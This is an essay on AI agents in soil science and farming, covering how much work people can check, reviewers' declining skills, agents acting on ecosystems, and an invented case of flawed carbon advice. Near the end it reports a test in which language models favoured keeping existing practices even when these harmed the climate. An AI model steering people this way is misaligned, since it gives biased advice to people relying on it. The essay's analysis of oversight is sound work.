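In *Artificial intelligence in soil science*, Wadoux (2025) expects AI to assist with nearly all research tasks while "the vision remains with the human". The review suggests, for example, that AI could read old soil profile descriptions into databases and process soil papers for meta-analyses. A person can easily check the first task by comparing the database with the original page.

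Wadoux also criticises soil scientists for neglecting explanation and for building too little soil knowledge into their algorithms. In the Sydney proposal, agents would suggest explanations, which responds to that criticism but moves AI into work that Wadoux reserves for people. In the British Society of Soil Science's announcement of the review, Wadoux says that truly creative and novel directions "come only from scientists". That claim is hard to defend as a general rule after Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, though soil science has nothing comparable yet.

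Vision and execution are also hard to separate because people learn judgement by doing the work. A scientist who has washed soil through a fine sieve knows that plant fragments sometimes slip through with the clay, and will ask whether this affected the German study that found no limit on mineral-associated carbon. Someone who has only read an agent's summary may not think to ask. Gerard Heuvelink, deputy editor of the journal that published the review, quoted Wadoux's prediction about human vision and added, "I sincerely hope Alexandre is right."

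### How fast people can check

Suppose a system produces 40 hypotheses a week about a carbon trial, and a soil scientist needs three hours to check each one against the cited papers and the trial data. With 12 hours a week, the scientist can check four. The other 36 join a queue, which reaches 360 after ten weeks and would grow faster with faster agents. The scientist could let the agents choose which four to check, but that would give much of the decision to AI judges, whose ratings agreed only weakly with scientists' ratings in the study by Bao and colleagues.

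Checking also uses up some of the time that agents save. Let m be the hours a person needs to do a task by hand, c the hours to check the agent's version, p the chance that it needs repair, and r the hours the repair takes. Delegating the task saves time on average only if:

c + p × r < m

Mohammad Hosseini, Maya Murad and David Resnik warn in *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* that finding and fixing an agent's errors can take more effort than existing methods. Suppose compiling a table of carbon measurements from 30 papers takes 40 hours by hand, checking an agent's draft takes 15 hours, and repairing a bad draft takes 30. Delegation then saves time on average if fewer than five in six drafts need repair. If the agent has not recorded where it found each number, checking might take 35 hours, and delegation would save time only if fewer than one in six drafts needed repair.

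Some checks need little expert time. A fixed program can recalculate a carbon stock, as Cheng and colleagues recommend, but testing a hypothesis about deep roots may take a five-year trial. An agent can also ask for help. Hosseini and colleagues describe ORGANA, a laboratory agent that flags ambiguous instructions, unexpected outcomes and outliers for researchers to review. These flags are useful, but they cannot reveal an error the agent has missed, such as a tenfold unit mistake that gives a believable carbon stock.

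### Keeping the skill to check

Today's senior researchers learned the foundations of their work before agents could do it, but Hosseini and colleagues worry about the next generation. Research guidelines increasingly tell scientists to verify what AI produces, but scientists who have lost the necessary skills or never learned them cannot. Agents are also likely to take over the routine jobs in which students and technicians now learn those skills. Hosseini and colleagues therefore suggest that scientists avoid fully automating some entry-level work, even if this takes more time. In soil science, good candidates would be reading original papers and separating loose carbon from mineral-associated carbon in the laboratory.

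Published data can get slightly worse even as agents improve, if reviewers become less able to spot errors. In a hypothetical example, an agent compiles 100 tables, 20 of which contain a serious error. Reviewers spot 80% of the errors and miss four. A better agent later makes only 10 errors, but by then the reviewers have stopped compiling tables themselves and spot only half, so they miss five.

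Hosseini and colleagues report no experiment of their own, and they write that empirical studies of delegating research tasks to machines are "sorely needed". Their concern about lost skill is plausible, but their essay cannot show how much skill soil scientists would lose, or how quickly.

A group of universities could test whether delegating work to agents weakens students' ability to find errors. They would randomly assign new doctoral students either to extract data and calculate stocks by hand for six months or to delegate this work to agents and check the results. All the students would then search, without AI, for the same 20 errors planted in a set of reports. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the rule of thumb for field plots gives 16 students per group to detect a 20-point difference and 64 to detect a 10-point one. The universities should also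 compare how much work each group completed, because a large gain in output might justify a small loss of skill.

A laboratory can monitor its reviewers by planting errors in agents' drafts and removing them afterwards. If the reviewers find 16 of 20, their true detection rate probably lies between about 58% and 92%. Even this wide range is much better than assuming that a person who signs off a draft has caught every error.

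### Agents that act on soils

So far the agents only advise. Rillig (2026), in *AI agency as a new force in global environmental change*, considers what could happen if they act. Agents may create other agents to help them, and Rillig thinks their number could make their effects on the environment very hard to foresee.

Agents could cause these effects directly by managing an ecosystem, for example by deciding how much fertiliser a field receives. They could also cause them indirectly while pursuing unrelated goals, in business or insurance for instance. Insurers' agents might raise the price of cover for wet fields. Farmers might then drain the fields to keep their premiums down, and the peat beneath would begin to decay.

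In the later essay on soils, Rillig expects agents to aim first at storing carbon, improving fertility and managing pollution, mostly in farm and urban soils. An agent with a narrow goal might supply fertiliser without regard for soil biodiversity, while one that reduced pollutants could do a lot of good. Robotic agriculture shows early steps towards this possible future, but agents are not yet in charge of ecosystems.

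Rillig, Armitage and colleagues seem to disagree in *Algorithmically-controlled ecosystems and biodiversity*, where they write that some farm or urban ecosystems are already machine-controlled. The difference is largely one of definition, because they include any ecosystem that contains robots or in which an algorithm controls at least one key process or property. A field with a weeding robot therefore qualifies even if the robot does no planning. They recommend building in fail-safes now, since malfunctions and cyberattacks could damage ecosystems on an unknown scale. They also warn that reliance on technology could erode traditional ecological knowledge, which would leave land managers with the same problem as the doctoral students.

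A developer can require approval for direct effects, for instance by having a named person confirm any fertiliser dose above a set limit. Approval does not work for the insurers' agents, because their supervisors are not thinking about peat. Someone would have to detect the change by monitoring the soil regularly.

### From data to action on farms

Farmers who use AI today mostly use it for much more modest tasks. *The first job AI found on farm?* (Morrison, 2026) reports on Catalyst Farming, a partnership of four large British farms with 7,500 hectares. The farmers use AI mainly to extract, standardise and combine data from many sources, and leave the decisions to people. They can imagine it becoming a virtual adviser on operational, financial and environmental questions. They also want better forecasts of soil moisture, which is where a digital twin has the most to offer. One obstacle is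 that their data sit in incompatible systems.

These farms are unusually well equipped to check an adviser. Raynham's *How a data analyst is improving 4 arable businesses in Norfolk* describes the full-time analyst the partners employ for their more than 700 fields. According to Catalyst Farming, the partners also scrutinise and discuss their farming techniques together, so advice that looks odd to one farmer may get a second opinion. But if an agent made one recommendation per field each week, the analyst would have less than three and a half minutes to check each one in a 40-hour week.

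Most farms have no analyst. According to the EU CAP Network's description of EARTHONE, a project covering parts of southern Europe, practitioners, especially smallholders, lack the skills and time to use evidence in daily decisions. An agent could help them by explaining a soil test in plain language, but the farmers who would benefit most would also be the least able to spot the agent's errors.

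Good advice may also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. *‘This is the end of the party now’* (Morrison, 2026) describes farmers and researchers who think data and technology will not restore Europe's soils without support from policy, business and institutions. Farmers already know a lot about their own soils, but rules can stop them from using that knowledge. In Greece, regulations hinder agroforestry, which combines trees with crops or livestock. A farmer there might be unable to plant the trees an agent recommends, even if they are ideal for the field.

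Governments can also pay for soil data without making full use of them. In *£65m soil scheme missed chance to build national picture*, Case (2026) reports that England's Sustainable Farming Incentive paid farmers more than £65 million for soil assessments. A national picture would have been a useful starting point for detecting the indirect effects Rillig describes.

### An agent's advice for one paddock

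In an invented case, an Australian farmer grows wheat on a 50-hectare paddock and burns the stubble every autumn. An agent advises leaving the stubble on the ground to store carbon and earn carbon payments. Each hectare has 4 tonnes of stubble containing 1.8 tonnes of carbon, which the agent reports as the annual gain per hectare.

The units and arithmetic are correct, but the conclusion is wrong because microbes return most of the carbon in stubble to the air. If 0.2 tonnes per hectare stays in the soil, the real gain is one ninth of the agent's figure. The agent also does not account for crown rot, a fungal disease of wheat that survives in stubble. Rillig anticipates this kind of conflict between storing carbon and controlling disease-causing organisms.

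The table is based on an assumed payment of $30 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Each tonne of carbon is equivalent to 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The assumed loss from crown rot is 0.3 tonnes of wheat per hectare, valued at $300 per tonne.

| Annual result for the paddock | Agent's estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon gained | 90 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| Carbon payment | $9,900 | $1,100 |
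| Wheat lost to crown rot | not considered | $4,500 |
| Balance | $9,900 gain | $3,400 loss |

No single person is well placed to find both mistakes, so each check needs a name beside it:

- The farmer checks the facts about the paddock, including the amount of stubble, the past crops and any earlier signs of disease.
- A soil scientist checks the carbon estimate and asks whether each figure refers to carbon added or carbon stored.
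- An agronomist has the stubble tested for the fungus and checks the effect on yields and income.
- The developer tests the agent on cases with known answers and keeps a record of the data and model version behind each recommendation.

The agronomist might also improve the advice. Stubble may be worth leaving because it protects soil from erosion and helps it keep moisture. Growing canola or chickpeas for a year or two would reduce the disease, because neither hosts the fungus. If the farmer still has doubts, leaving the stubble on 5 hectares first would cut the expected loss to $340. The farmer would learn little about carbon in one season, but could find out whether the disease is a serious problem.

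These checks only apply to advice that the agent gives. If it had told the farmer to carry on burning, nobody would have called in a soil scientist. *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (DeWeerdt, 2026) reports on a test with 28,800 prompts in which language models recommended keeping the existing course 7.5 times as often as changing it, including in cases where that course was bad for the climate. Farm advice may be different, but the agronomist can test for this bias by describing the same paddock twice, once with burning as the current practice and once with the stubble left in place. If the agent recommends the current practice both times, the agronomist can learn little about the paddock from its advice.

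If everyone misses the mistake, the farmer loses the wheat and gets the money back only if someone else has agreed to pay or a court orders it. Hosseini and colleagues describe how such cases can leave no one fully to blame, because a machine cannot be held accountable and a person who lacked the training or ability to check its work is not fully responsible. They compare researchers who rely too much on agents to drivers who crash while using Tesla's driving assistance. An agronomist with three minutes per recommendation is similarly limited in checking the work, so much of the responsibility should fall on the company that set the workload.

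Hosseini and colleagues suggest that research teams have an "AI guarantor" who takes responsibility for the integrity of AI-assisted work. A firm that sells farm advice could likewise name someone who signs each recommendation and has the time and authority to reject it. The firm's contract could require it to pay for errors that a competent check would have caught, such as counting all the carbon in the stubble as stored. The developer could cover faults that the firm had no way to detect. The farmer would still bear the ordinary risks of farming, such as a dry spring.
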